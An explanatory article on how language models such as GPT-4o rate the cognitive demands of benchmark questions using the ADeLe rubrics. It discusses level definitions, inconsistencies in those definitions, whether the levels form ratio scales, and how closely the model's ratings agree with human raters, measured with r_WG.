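# Rating how demanding benchmark questions are with language models and fixed rubrics, and how reliable the ratings are

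## What does it mean to rate how demanding a question is?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called items, that researchers use to test AI systems. The result is usually one figure, the percentage of items a system gets right, which doesn't show what the items required. Demand rating adds that information. A rater uses a written scale, or rubric, to judge how much an item needs one capability, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. The rater gives the item a level from 0 (not at all) to 5 (a very great deal). In recent work, the rater is often a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

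The best-developed method for using fixed rubrics to rate how demanding questions are comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, called the DeLeAn set, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o use them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The rated questions make up the ADeLe battery.

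An item's demand profile is its set of levels on all the scales. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the test-taker is told that every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E, and has to say what follows about A and E. Nothing follows, because the Bs that are Cs need not be As. They suggest that this item may be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for mind modelling, which is working out what others believe, want or feel. The Sally–Anne task, a classic test in child psychology, has a different profile. Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. This item may be level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

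### Demand and difficulty

In everyday speech we would call the syllogism difficult, but examination researchers use the word more narrowly. *The Demands of Examination Syllabuses and Question Papers* (Pollitt, Ahmed and Crisp, 2007) defines difficulty as a statistical measure of how well a particular group did on a question. It defines demands as the mental processes that a typical student presumably has to carry out to answer the question. Experienced people judge demands before the test, and statisticians calculate difficulty afterwards.

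Two questions from an international mathematics study of the 1990s show why the distinction between demand and difficulty matters. One was the subtraction 6000 − 2369, and the other asked for a fraction larger than 2/7. Scottish children succeeded on 75% and 76% of attempts, so the questions were about equally difficult in Scotland. In England the rates were 59% and 79%. Pollitt and colleagues infer that the demands were the same in both countries because the questions were identical. They attribute England's lower success rate on the subtraction to how and when schools there taught it.

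That inference depends on the word "typical". A pupil who has practised borrowing across zeros can follow a routine where another has to think, so their mental steps differ. The same problem arises when a language model's training data included the item or a very similar one.

Item response theory, the standard statistical toolkit of testing, improves on the raw pass rate. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly is

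$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ governs how sharply success falls off around it. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Because the method estimates abilities and difficulties together, a weak class does not automatically make an item look hard. But the estimates still come from a group's answers, and the group usually fixes the zero and the unit of the scale.

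This works well enough with people, because human populations change slowly. Zhou and colleagues object that the population of AI systems keeps changing, so the estimates shift whenever new models are added. They point to factor analysis, a related technique that looks for a few hidden traits behind many scores. One factor analysis of language models found three traits, and another a few months later found only one.

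Some researchers try to estimate $b$ from a question's text instead of trialling the question with students. Hoyl (2026), in *Synthetic Student Responses*, combines linguistic features of a question with features that a language model extracts. Although this closely resembles demand rating, it still estimates difficulty for students, and the estimate is judged against student results.

A question's rated demand is designed not to depend on who takes the test. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the advantage with Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. The model scored 62% on nearly 3,800 items in which no other demand was rated higher than knowledge of the natural sciences. Copying the 699 level-5 items among them 500 times would lower its score to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe a model by its ability on each scale, which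 is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama's ability on the natural sciences scale is 4.3, with or without the copies.

The levels are not completely independent of human populations, though. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues adopted the rule of thumb that roughly one person in $10^{l-1}$ should be able to solve an item of level $l$, which means one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. They used the rule to write the rubrics and did not test thousands of people on each item. The rule still ties the meaning of a level to an imagined human population, and their own Sally–Anne example fits it poorly, since most schoolchildren pass that task.

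Difficulty can also change while the group and the intended demands stay the same. Pollitt and colleagues describe a geography question that asked pupils for the shape of a valley along a cross-section. Only 8% succeeded, but 37% did when the researchers printed the word "shape" in bold and tried the question again. Another geography question gave sub-headings to help pupils organise their answers. Pupils averaged 33% of the marks with the sub-headings, and a comparable group averaged 60% without them. Examiners had not foreseen either effect. Pollitt and colleagues conclude that ratings of demand will never predict pass rates accurately, and they prefer to treat the ratings as a record of what the question-writer intended.

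Zhou and colleagues use their ratings to predict success, so they rate some sources of difficulty separately, as extraneous dimensions. One is volume, which tracks the time a competent person would need. Ten easy additions that count as correct only if all ten are right make a harder item than one addition, even though the arithmetic is no more advanced, and the volume scale is meant to capture that difference. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item has appeared in books, in tests or on the internet. Unguessability is the chance that someone who guesses will be wrong, which is 75% with four options.

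### Rating a question and grading an answer

Demand rating is easy to confuse with grading, which language models also do, because both produce a small whole number. In demand rating, an annotator (a person or language model) applies a rubric to an item without seeing a reply from the subject model, the AI system under test. A grader needs that reply, along with the item and the reference answer.

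In the ADeLe work, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded replies from 1 (surely incorrect) to 5 (surely correct). A grade of 4 means that a reply to the syllogism is probably right, while a demand rating of 4 for logical reasoning means that the syllogism requires a lot of it. Zhou and colleagues discarded the roughly 12% of items on which the two graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's own replies. They also checked 100 gradings by hand and found that 98 were correct.

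A wrong grade distorts a subject model's success rate, and therefore the estimate of its ability, but does not affect the item's demand level, while a wrong demand level misplaces the item on the demand scale for every subject model. GPT-4o served as an annotator, a grader and one of the 15 subject models.

### From examination papers to language models

Sorting questions by the thinking they require is much older than AI benchmarks. In 1956 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom published a taxonomy of educational objectives with six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Recalling the date of a treaty is knowledge, the lowest level, while weighing the evidence for a historian's thesis is evaluation, the highest. British examination boards built simplified versions of the taxonomy into their syllabuses, but Pollitt and colleagues found very few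 studies in which judges had used it to classify individual questions.

A single scale cannot show that one question is abstract but simple and another is concrete but complex. In 1981, Edwards and Dall'Alba, two researchers in Australia, divided the demands of school science into four six-level scales, for complexity, openness, implicitness and abstraction. In the late 1990s, researchers at the Cambridge examination board adapted these into the CRAS scales, named after complexity, resources, abstractness and strategy. The resources scale measures how far a question gives students exactly the information they need. Strategy later became two scales, one for planning a solution and one for organising the answer.

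CRAS gave judges a good deal of discretion. According to *Evaluating the CRAS framework*, the Australian scale explicitly described 20 of its 24 levels, while CRAS described only levels 2 and 4 of each dimension, eight descriptions in all. The looser wording let examiners in any subject apply their own professional judgement, but it also made the numbers relative, as Cambridge Assessment's *Using the CRAS framework to measure the demand of exam questions* acknowledges. Pollitt and colleagues explain that judges tend to use the middle category for whatever is typical in their experience, so a 3 from someone who knows examinations for sixteen-year-olds may not mean the same as a 3 from someone who knows the next stage up.

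Such ratings could still be informative within one study. In a comparison of second-year A-level papers, judges gave biology a mean rating of 2.9, sociology 4.2 and psychology 4.4, although psychology had a reputation at the time as the easy option. But Pollitt and colleagues saw "no prospect" of objective scales for demands, and they doubted that the separate demands could validly be added into one total. Zhou and colleagues don't add them, and instead report a profile with a separate rating for each demand. They do think the scales can be objective, and they write a description and three example items for every level, with 0 meaning that the demand is entirely absent.

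Their list of capabilities comes instead from research on jobs. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) studied which occupations AI research was most likely to affect. They connected 59 work tasks to 328 AI benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities. Six annotators marked the abilities that each work task inherently required, discussed the results, and then marked them again. An ability counted if at least two annotators had marked it. For example, "Calculate prices, costs or budgets" received six votes for quantitative and logical reasoning and one each for memory and metacognition, so only that first ability was kept. AI specialists made the same yes-or-no judgements for the benchmarks.

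A yes-or-no label for quantitative reasoning cannot distinguish adding up a shopping bill from writing an Olympiad proof, since both need it. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language introduction to the newer method, uses nearly the same contrast to explain why the method's scores run from 0 to 5. Tolan and colleagues also labelled whole benchmarks, even though the questions within a benchmark can vary enormously in how demanding they are.

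In 2024 the work moved to single items, with a language model as annotator. In *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo studied how much of a model's success or failure on a task came from the language in it and how much from other components, such as reasoning or specialised common sense. They had language models annotate meta-features, which are properties that bear on how hard a question is, rather than clues to its answer. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues call this method similar to their own, but on a smaller scale. The earlier method gave the annotator examples of each level without detailed rubrics, and it had no scales for knowledge. For DeLeAn, Zhou and colleagues divided seven of the 14 abilities into 11 scales, then added five for knowledge and one each for atypicality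 and volume. Unguessability is a percentage and is not one of these 18 scales.

The most obvious reason to have a model do the rating is the time it would take people. When Zhou and colleagues had people apply the rubrics to a small sample, rating 50 items on one scale usually took a person 30 to 60 minutes. The whole battery needs 289,944 ratings, which at that pace would take one person about 2,900 to 5,800 hours, or a year and a half to three years of full-time work, for just one rating per item on each scale. Every new benchmark would add more hours. Fatigue may also be a problem, since some raters could not explain their own ratings afterwards and Zhou and colleagues suspect they were tired.

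### What would make a rating trustworthy

Ratings are useful only if they are reliable and valid. A rating is reliable to the extent that it stays the same when the rater, the occasion or the wording changes. In research on examinations, Pollitt and colleagues report that judges' ratings of the same syllabus on the same scale sometimes covered the full range, and that nobody had established whether a judge would give the same ratings on another day.

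Validity is the extent to which a rating measures what it is meant to measure. An annotator that rated quantitative reasoning by counting the digits in a question would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would rate a long addition problem as more demanding than a short but difficult problem in number theory.

Demand levels have no answer key, and Zhou and colleagues say that human ratings are not a gold standard either. For further support, they use the levels to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They do this with an assessor, a small model that estimates from a question's features whether a given subject model will get it right, without running the subject model on it. They train a separate assessor on each subject model's past results. Each assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its inputs are the 18 demand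 levels and unguessability.

They score assessors partly by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Suppose an assessor gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two items that the subject model answers correctly, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that it fails. Of the four possible pairings of a success with a failure, the assessor has three in the right order and one wrong (0.6 against 0.7), so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75, even though the probabilities for the successes would then be far too low.

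A high AUROC is evidence that the levels contain information about what makes questions hard for a model, but it is weaker evidence that each scale measures what it is named for. For example, if the logical reasoning ratings actually tracked question length, and the subject model failed more often on long questions, the assessor would still predict well.

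## How does a language model turn a rubric and a question into a level?

GPT-4o rates a question on one scale at a time. It receives the full text of the scale's rubric and then the question, writes out its reasoning, and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. Zhou and colleagues did this 18 times for every question, once per scale. The table below lists the scales, and its last column gives GPT-4o's ratings of a published example from MedCalcBench, a benchmark of medical calculations. The example question is about a 58-year-old male patient.

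| Scale | What the item may require | Level of the medical item |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | | |
| Attention and scan | Finding and following particular elements in a body of information | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 3 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, reasoning from examples and by analogy | 0 |
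| Identifying relevant information | Sorting what helps from what doesn't | 2 |
| Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering one's own thinking | 2 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Judging whether one knows something | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want or feel | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises to reach a conclusion | 3 |
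| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities | 2 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Picturing positions and predicting how objects behave | 0 |
| **Knowledge** | | |
| Applied sciences and professions | Medicine, law, engineering, business | 5 |
| Customary everyday knowledge | What people pick up from daily life and the media | 0 |
| Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science, statistics | 2 |
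| Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology, astronomy | 4 |
| Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature, philosophy | 0 |
| **Extraneous** | | |
| Atypicality | Coping with an unfamiliar question | 3 |
| Volume | Time to read and complete the task | 2 |

Several of the cognitive scales come from splitting broader ones. Zhou and colleagues separated comprehension from expression because some tasks need only comprehension, as when a student reads a long passage and ticks a box. They divided metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, into three scales because they found that the term covered very different ideas. They added the knowledge scales because a test-taker can reason well without knowing any chemistry. Everyday knowledge includes things like sports players and local traditions, but not common sense, such as knowing to eat soup with a spoon.

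Unguessability, the nineteenth dimension, is measured differently. Zhou and colleagues' prompt gives the model the question and its reference answer, and the model replies with the number of possible choices or the word "open". A yes-or-no question counts as 2 and a question about a day of the week as 7, even if the question lists no options. According to the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, unguessability is then calculated from that number. Seven choices give an unguessability of about 86%.

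### Three rubrics, level by level

Each rubric starts with a general description of the capability. Six levels follow, each with a name from "None" to "Very High", a short description, and usually three example tasks, called anchors. The top level is "5+" because the scales have no upper limit in principle. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 5 because they think people and language models struggle to make finer distinctions with a single rubric.

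The rubric for the natural sciences follows the school system. Level 0 is for items that need no science, such as working out the cost of groceries. Level 1 is elementary-school knowledge, such as the cycle of day and night, and level 2 is middle-school knowledge, such as the water cycle. Level 3 is high-school knowledge, such as the ideal gas law, and level 4 is undergraduate knowledge, such as molecular orbital theory. Level 5+ is knowledge from graduate study and beyond, such as string theory. The rater has to consider only the depth of knowledge an item needs and ignore any reasoning it also needs.

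From level 1 upwards, these anchors are topics rather than questions, so the rater still has to judge how far into a topic a question goes. Some topics are also hard to assign to a level. The companion rubric for formal sciences lists the names and properties of basic shapes as an anchor for level 1, and "basic geometric shapes and their properties" as an anchor for level 3.

Logical reasoning has no school system to follow, so its levels depend on how many statements the solver has to combine and how complicated they are. The rubric covers only deduction, in the broad sense of applying rules or procedures step by step:

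- **Level 0** requires none, as in naming the capital of Austria.
- **Level 1** requires one obvious step, such as saying what day follows Monday.
- **Level 2** covers simple syllogisms. All mammals are warm-blooded and all whales are mammals, so all whales are warm-blooded.
- **Level 3** requires linking several statements, some of them negative. No reptiles have fur, all snakes are reptiles and some pets are snakes, so some pets have no fur.
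- **Level 4** covers long chains of deduction. The syllogism about A and E is an anchor here, and so is a puzzle about the order in which a producer can record seven albums under five conditions.
- **Level 5+** covers intricate or abstract deduction. In one anchor, someone cuts a polygon with 2,019 sides along 2,019 diagonals, each joining a corner to the corner three places along, and the solver has to find the smallest possible number of pieces.

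Level 1 also includes computing the standard deviation of six numbers, because someone who knows the formula only has to follow it. Knowing the formula belongs on the formal sciences scale.

The polygon puzzle appears again in the spatial rubric, as an anchor for level 1. Raters using that rubric must consider the least spatial way to solve a task, and Zhou and colleagues evidently think this puzzle needs a lot of deduction and very little visualization. Using the same puzzle twice shows raters that a question's subject, here geometry, does not determine its level.

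Some anchors closely resemble items that GPT-4o had to rate. One level-2 anchor for logical reasoning gives formulas for the changing prices of beef and chicken and asks what beef cost when the two prices were equal. The battery contains almost the same question, so GPT-4o could find that item's level in the rubric. The rubrics for relevant information, mind modelling and atypicality each include a puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The battery has 1,055 such puzzles, all from the TruthQuest benchmark. Their levels on these three scales may depend more on the level the rubric writers gave the anchor than on GPT-4o's own assessment.

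Calibrating knowns and unknowns, the least familiar of the three scales, rates how hard it is to tell whether one knows the answer, rather than how hard it is to know it. Level 0 therefore includes the name of Taylor Swift's maternal grandmother, because most people can tell at once that they don't know it. Level 1 includes the question of how many hairs Barack Obama had on a particular morning, to which the right response is that nobody can know. Level 2 includes saying something that shows how good one's Estonian is. A simple Sudoku is at level 3, because the solver has to keep the numbers that are certain apart from those that are only likely. At level 4, the respondent decides which diagnoses they can confidently rule out for a patient with fever, fatigue and joint pain, and which need more tests. Level 5+ includes estimating the chance of winning a poker hand against five opponents.

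This scale is harder to apply than the others because the level depends on who is answering. The Estonian anchor comes with a note that the respondent knows a little of the language. For someone who knows none, the task would presumably be level 0. Several anchors also require people to assess their own answers, which ordinary benchmark questions rarely do. To rate an ordinary question, the annotator has to imagine a respondent and that respondent's doubts.

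### The prompt

Zhou and colleagues used the same template for all 18 scales. It introduces the rubric as a description of six levels of the named demand, then gives the full rubric and the question. The model is then asked to reason step by step before giving a score, and to finish with a set sentence that ends in the integer, so that a program can extract the score without interpreting the reasoning. The template does not include the reference answer, so GPT-4o has to work out what a solution would involve.

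The researchers used a fixed version of GPT-4o, the "0513" checkpoint, as the annotator. They set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0, so that it always chose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They limited each response to 1,000 tokens, which left room for the reasoning in nearly all cases and kept the cost down. They credit much of the quality of the ratings to the anchors, which serve as examples for the model to imitate.

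The separate ratings for the medical item show how demanding each part of it is. According to its developers, MedCalcBench tests whether a model can recall medical formulas, extract the relevant details about a patient, and do the arithmetic. GPT-4o rated this item 5 for applied sciences and 4 for natural sciences, so the medicine is at graduate level. It gave only a 2 for finding the relevant information and a 2 for quantitative reasoning, the same level as finding the price of a $50 shirt after a 20% discount. Logical reasoning is a 3, and the volume rating of 2 means that a competent person would need one to ten minutes. These ratings suggest that if an AI system fails this item, its medical knowledge is the first thing to check.

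Another published example, a question about a Baron Todd, has a highest level of 3, for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, and is at 0 on the other four knowledge scales. It and the previous item are both at 2 for volume and 0 for mind modelling, but a system could easily pass one and fail the other.

### Choosing the items

Zhou and colleagues looked for questions by searching the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences for papers with "bench" in the title, and added benchmarks from other venues. They kept a benchmark only if models about as capable as GPT-4 scored below 75% on it. Its questions had to have objective answers that a language model could check, and multiple-choice questions needed at least four options. They rejected benchmarks with content that the source paper described as AI-generated. This left 20 benchmarks from nine papers, with 63 tasks in total. They randomly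 sampled up to 500 items from each task, which gave 21,996 items.

They then had GPT-4o look for faulty items. It gave each one a score from 1 to 5 for the accuracy of the reference answer, for objectivity, and for clarity, and they removed every item with a 1 on any of these. That took out 16% and left 18,462. A researcher checked 50 of the items with a 1 on each indicator:

| GPT-4o's complaint | Researcher agreed | Disagreed | Was uncertain |
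|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer inaccurate | 32% | 6% | 62% |
| Question subjective | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| Question ambiguous | 70% | 22% | 8% |

GPT-4o may have rejected correct reference answers to questions that were too hard for it, which would have removed some of the most demanding items. In most cases, the researcher could not tell whether the answer was right. Zhou and colleagues accept that they lost some good items, but they consider this loss small compared with the benefit of removing many bad ones.

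GPT-4o gave no usable demand rating for another 0.9% of items, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the question. Dropping these left 18,291 items. The last cut removed the 12% on which the two graders did not clearly agree, leaving 16,108 items in the battery. Each item has 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

The battery is an uneven sample of possible questions. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from law to physics, supplies 5,431 items, or a third of the total. (The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence website gives the total as 16,308 because its subtotal for MMLU-Pro is 200 too high.) TimeBench, a collection of tests about dates and the order of events, supplies another 3,102. Most of the benchmarks require no mind modelling or spatial reasoning. There are also few easy questions, as one would expect after a search for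 benchmarks that were hard for GPT-4, and hardly any items are below level 2 on every scale.

### What a level is supposed to mean

The rubrics for logical reasoning and natural sciences share only the level numbers. A rating of 3 on one should be comparable to a rating of 3 on the other because of a rule of thumb that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve an item of level $l$.

Zhou and colleagues first worked out the rule for the knowledge scales, using figures on how many people reach each stage of education and allowing for how people specialise as they go further. Specialisation must account for much of the steep fall from level to level. Far more than one adult in a thousand has a degree, but only some of those degrees cover molecular orbital theory, the kind of topic found at level 4. The researchers then used the same rule of thumb for the other scales.

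The 2025 preprint also has a more formal rule, based on samples of $10^l$ people. An item's level is the "highest" number $l$ for which at least 95% of such samples contain someone who answers correctly. If a share $p$ of the population can solve the item, the chance that a random sample of $n$ people includes at least one solver is $1-(1-p)^n$. Requiring this to be at least 0.95, with $n = 10^l$, gives

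$$p \ge 1 - 0.05^{1/10^l}$$

For level 1, which means samples of ten people, the share must be at least 26%. This minimum falls to about 3% for level 2 and 0.3% for level 3.

"Highest" seems to be a slip for "lowest". If samples of ten people nearly always include a solver, so do samples of a hundred or a thousand, so there is no highest number. The rule makes sense with "lowest", because the level then gives, in powers of ten, how many people one must sample to be almost sure of including someone who can solve the item.

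Read this way, the formal rule assigns each level a range of success rates, and from level 2 upwards the rate given by the rule of thumb falls inside that range. For example, if 10% of people can solve an item, a sample needs 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Ten people are too few and a hundred are enough, so the item is level 2 under both rules. The rules differ for an item that everyone can solve, which is level 1 by the rule of thumb and level 0 by the formal rule.

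A later paper by an overlapping team defines the levels differently. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, specify that the population is that of the whole world, and express the level of an item as a logarithm of the share who succeed. They first attribute to the original work the formula

$$L = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\sqrt{10}}{p}\right)$$

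which gives 3.2% at level 2 and so nearly matches the minimum under the formal rule. But the ranges they list next, from 10–100% for levels between 0 and 1 down to 0.1–1% for levels between 2 and 3, fit the simpler formula $L = -\log_{10} p$, which they go on to use for their own recalibration.

| Level | Rule of thumb | Formal rule, reading "lowest" | Ranges in Romero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
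| 0 | not defined | 95% or more | 10–100% |
| 1 | everyone | 26–95% | 1–10% |
| 2 | 10% | 3–26% | 0.1–1% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.3–3% | 0.01–0.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.03–0.3% | 0.001–0.01% |

An item that one person in 20 can solve is therefore level 2 under both earlier rules and level 1 under the later ranges. The preprint contains a similar inconsistency. When Zhou and colleagues convert unguessability into a level, they put a question with ten options at level 1 because one person in ten would guess correctly, but their rule of thumb puts one in ten at level 2.

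A difference of one level may not matter much for a rough guide. A more serious problem is that some rubrics contradict all three versions of the rule. In the rubric for everyday knowledge, level 2 is for things that most adults in a society know, such as its major holidays. "Most" means more than half, but no version allows a success rate above 26% at level 2. The rubric for volume has no clear connection with the rule. One of its level-5+ anchors is checking more than 2,000 simple geography exercises, which would take over 16 hours, but far more than one person in ten thousand could do it.

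The rule of thumb is also hard to apply to a single scale, because an item has 18 levels but only one success rate in a population. By the rule, the medical item's 5 for applied sciences means that one person in ten thousand can solve it, and its 2 for quantitative reasoning means that one in ten can. These cannot both be the share of people who solve the item. The rule works only if it refers to people who have everything else the item needs, so that one person in ten, say, could do the arithmetic if somebody else supplied the medicine. That reading is reasonable, but the rule as written does not include it, and ordinary test results would not show the figure directly.

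### Is level 4 twice as demanding as level 2?

Zhou and colleagues make a still stronger claim, that the levels form ratio scales. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 classified scales by what their numbers can properly be used for. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order is meaningful. An interval scale also has equal steps, so the difference between 10 °C and 20 °C is the same as between 20 °C and 30 °C. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, which makes ratios meaningful. Four metres is twice as long as two metres, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because 0 °C is not an absence of heat.

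They want to be able to say that an item at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. Their best argument is that the scale has a true zero. The first level of most rubrics describes a demand that is absent, and an annotator can usually recognise that. They also argue that a true zero suits AI better than it suits people, because nobody has zero ability, but a computer given no computing time can do nothing.

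Their own definition of a level makes this hard to defend. Suppose we measure demand by how rare the people who can meet it are, in powers of ten. Under the rule of thumb, level 2 means one person in $10^1$ and level 4 means one in $10^3$, so demand triples between them. Under the simpler formula that Romero and colleagues use, level $l$ means one person in $10^l$, so demand doubles. The ratio depends on where zero is, and the versions of the rule place it differently.

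The claim fails more plainly for Volume, the only scale with physical units. Zhou and colleagues define level 2 as one to ten minutes and level 4 as 100 to 1,000 minutes, a hundred times as long. The steps from level 2 upwards are equal in that each multiplies the time by ten. But level 0 covers anything under one second, which is a convenient cut-off rather than zero time.

They offer another interpretation in terms of log odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Doubling the level, they write, halves the log odds of a correct answer. Romero and colleagues repeat this. But it does not follow from the logistic curve that Zhou and colleagues fit to a model's results. In the notation of item response theory, with an item's level in place of its difficulty $b$, the log odds are

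$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a(\theta - b)$$

which falls by the same amount with each level. Take Llama-3.1-405B, with its ability of 4.3 on the natural sciences scale, and let $a$ be 1 for simplicity. The log odds are 2.3 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 4, so doubling the level reduces them to about an eighth. At level 5 they are negative. Doubling the level halves the log odds only when the starting level happens to be a third of the model's ability.

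A related claim holds for the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory. The model can be written so that the odds of success equal ability divided by difficulty, so doubling the difficulty halves the odds. But difficulty in that version is the exponential of $b$, so the claim would apply to a transformed scale, not to levels 0 to 5 as they stand.

Even if we give up on ratios, the steps between levels may not be equal. Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers often treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval scales. This often does little harm, but it isn't evidence that the steps are equal. They also say that they chose the pace of each scale so that levels would correspond across dimensions, but the annotator never sees the rule they used. The logical reasoning rubric given to GPT-4o describes level 3 as involving "multi-step logical deductions" and level 4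 as involving "complex chains of logical deductions". It doesn't mention one person in a hundred or one in a thousand. The steps are equal only if the rubric's writers chose descriptions and anchors that happen to be a factor of ten apart, and they did not calibrate those choices on people. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the population behind the levels is not calibrated, within a scale or between scales, and they try to estimate each scale's step size from human test results.

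Whether the levels must be evenly spaced or comparable across scales depends on how they are used. Saying that one item needs more logical reasoning than another requires only that the levels be in the right order. Fitting a curve through the levels to obtain an ability of 4.3 treats the steps as equal, and claiming that a model is better at reasoning than at chemistry requires a level to mean the same on both scales. The assessors that predict success use only the order of the levels. A random forest divides items at cut-offs such as "level 3 or above", and stretching or shrinking the gaps between levels would leave the same items on each side. The ratings could therefore predict success equally well with very uneven steps, so accurate predictions are not evidence that the steps are equal.

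## How closely do people and the model agree, and what does the figure mean?

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's levels with those of five of the paper's co-authors. For each of the 18 scales, they drew 50 items at random, with at least three at every level. The levels used for this draw must have been GPT-4o's, since nobody had yet rated the items by hand. Three of the five raters then independently applied the scale's rubric to each item, so settling 900 levels took 2,700 human ratings. At the pace the raters reported, an equal share of this work would have taken each person about five to eleven hours.

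The raters then met to agree on one level for each item. If the highest and lowest of the three ratings were two or more levels apart, they discussed the item until they reached a consensus. Otherwise the majority decided, so ratings of 3, 3 and 4 became a 3. The result is called a Delphi consensus, after an established method of pooling expert opinion. Delphi panels usually collect opinions anonymously over several rounds so that nobody defers to a confident colleague, as can happen in an open meeting.

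The index $r_{WG}$ measures agreement. It is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they vary as much as random ratings would. The table shows $r_{WG}$ among the three people before they met, and between their consensus and GPT-4o.

| Scale | Among the people | Consensus and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Applied sciences and professions | 0.73 | 0.75 |
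| Mind modelling and social cognition | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Identifying relevant information | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Atypicality | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Volume | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Customary everyday knowledge | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Formal sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 |
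| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Critical thinking processes | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Verbal expression | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Attention and scan | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Verbal comprehension | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| **Mean** | **0.83** | **0.86** |

At the meeting, the raters found several reasons for their disagreements besides tiredness. Some, mostly those whose main daily language is not English, had misunderstood words or technical terms. Some items were beyond the raters' expertise. Cultural differences also affected the ratings, especially on some of the knowledge scales, which would help explain why the two lowest human figures are for knowledge. On social sciences, the consensus agrees well with GPT-4o, so discussion seems to have solved much of the problem. Discussion did not do the same for applied sciences, because of a disagreement about what belongs on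 that scale.

The 2025 preprint calls the figures in the right-hand column Spearman correlations in its results section and $r_{WG}$ in its methods section. The supplement to the *Nature* version shows that they are $r_{WG}$ values, since Zhou and colleagues repeat the same numbers there, scale by scale, under that label. The two measures can give very different results. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order in which two raters place the items, so a rater who scored every item exactly one level higher than the other would still have a correlation of 1, but an $r_{WG}$ of 0.83.

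### How the index works

James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, set out the index for a group of judges who all rate one thing, such as several reviewers assessing a single manuscript. It compares the variance of their ratings, $s^2$, with the variance $\sigma^2$ that we would expect if they picked levels at random:

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

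In the usual version, which Zhou and colleagues use, a random choice is equally likely to be any level. The variance of a random choice among $A$ equally spaced levels is $(A^2-1)/12$, so for the six levels from 0 to 5 it is 35/12, or about 2.92.

Now take two ratings that are $d$ levels apart, such as the consensus and GPT-4o's rating. Each is $d/2$ from their average, so their squared deviations add up to $d^2/2$. Sample variance divides this by one less than the number of ratings, which is 1 here, and so gives

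$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{d^2/2}{35/12} = 1 - \frac{6d^2}{35}$$

Population variance divides by the number of ratings instead, which halves the penalty for every gap:

| Levels apart | With sample variance | With population variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 3 | −0.54 | 0.23 |
| 4 | −1.74 | −0.37 |
| 5 | −3.29 | −1.14 |

The published results fit sample variance. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues provide a grid showing how many items received each combination of consensus level and GPT-4o level. On critical thinking processes, the two levels matched on 27 of the 50 items, were one level apart on 22 and two levels apart on one. With sample variance, these counts give an average of 0.91, the published figure, whereas population variance would give 0.96.

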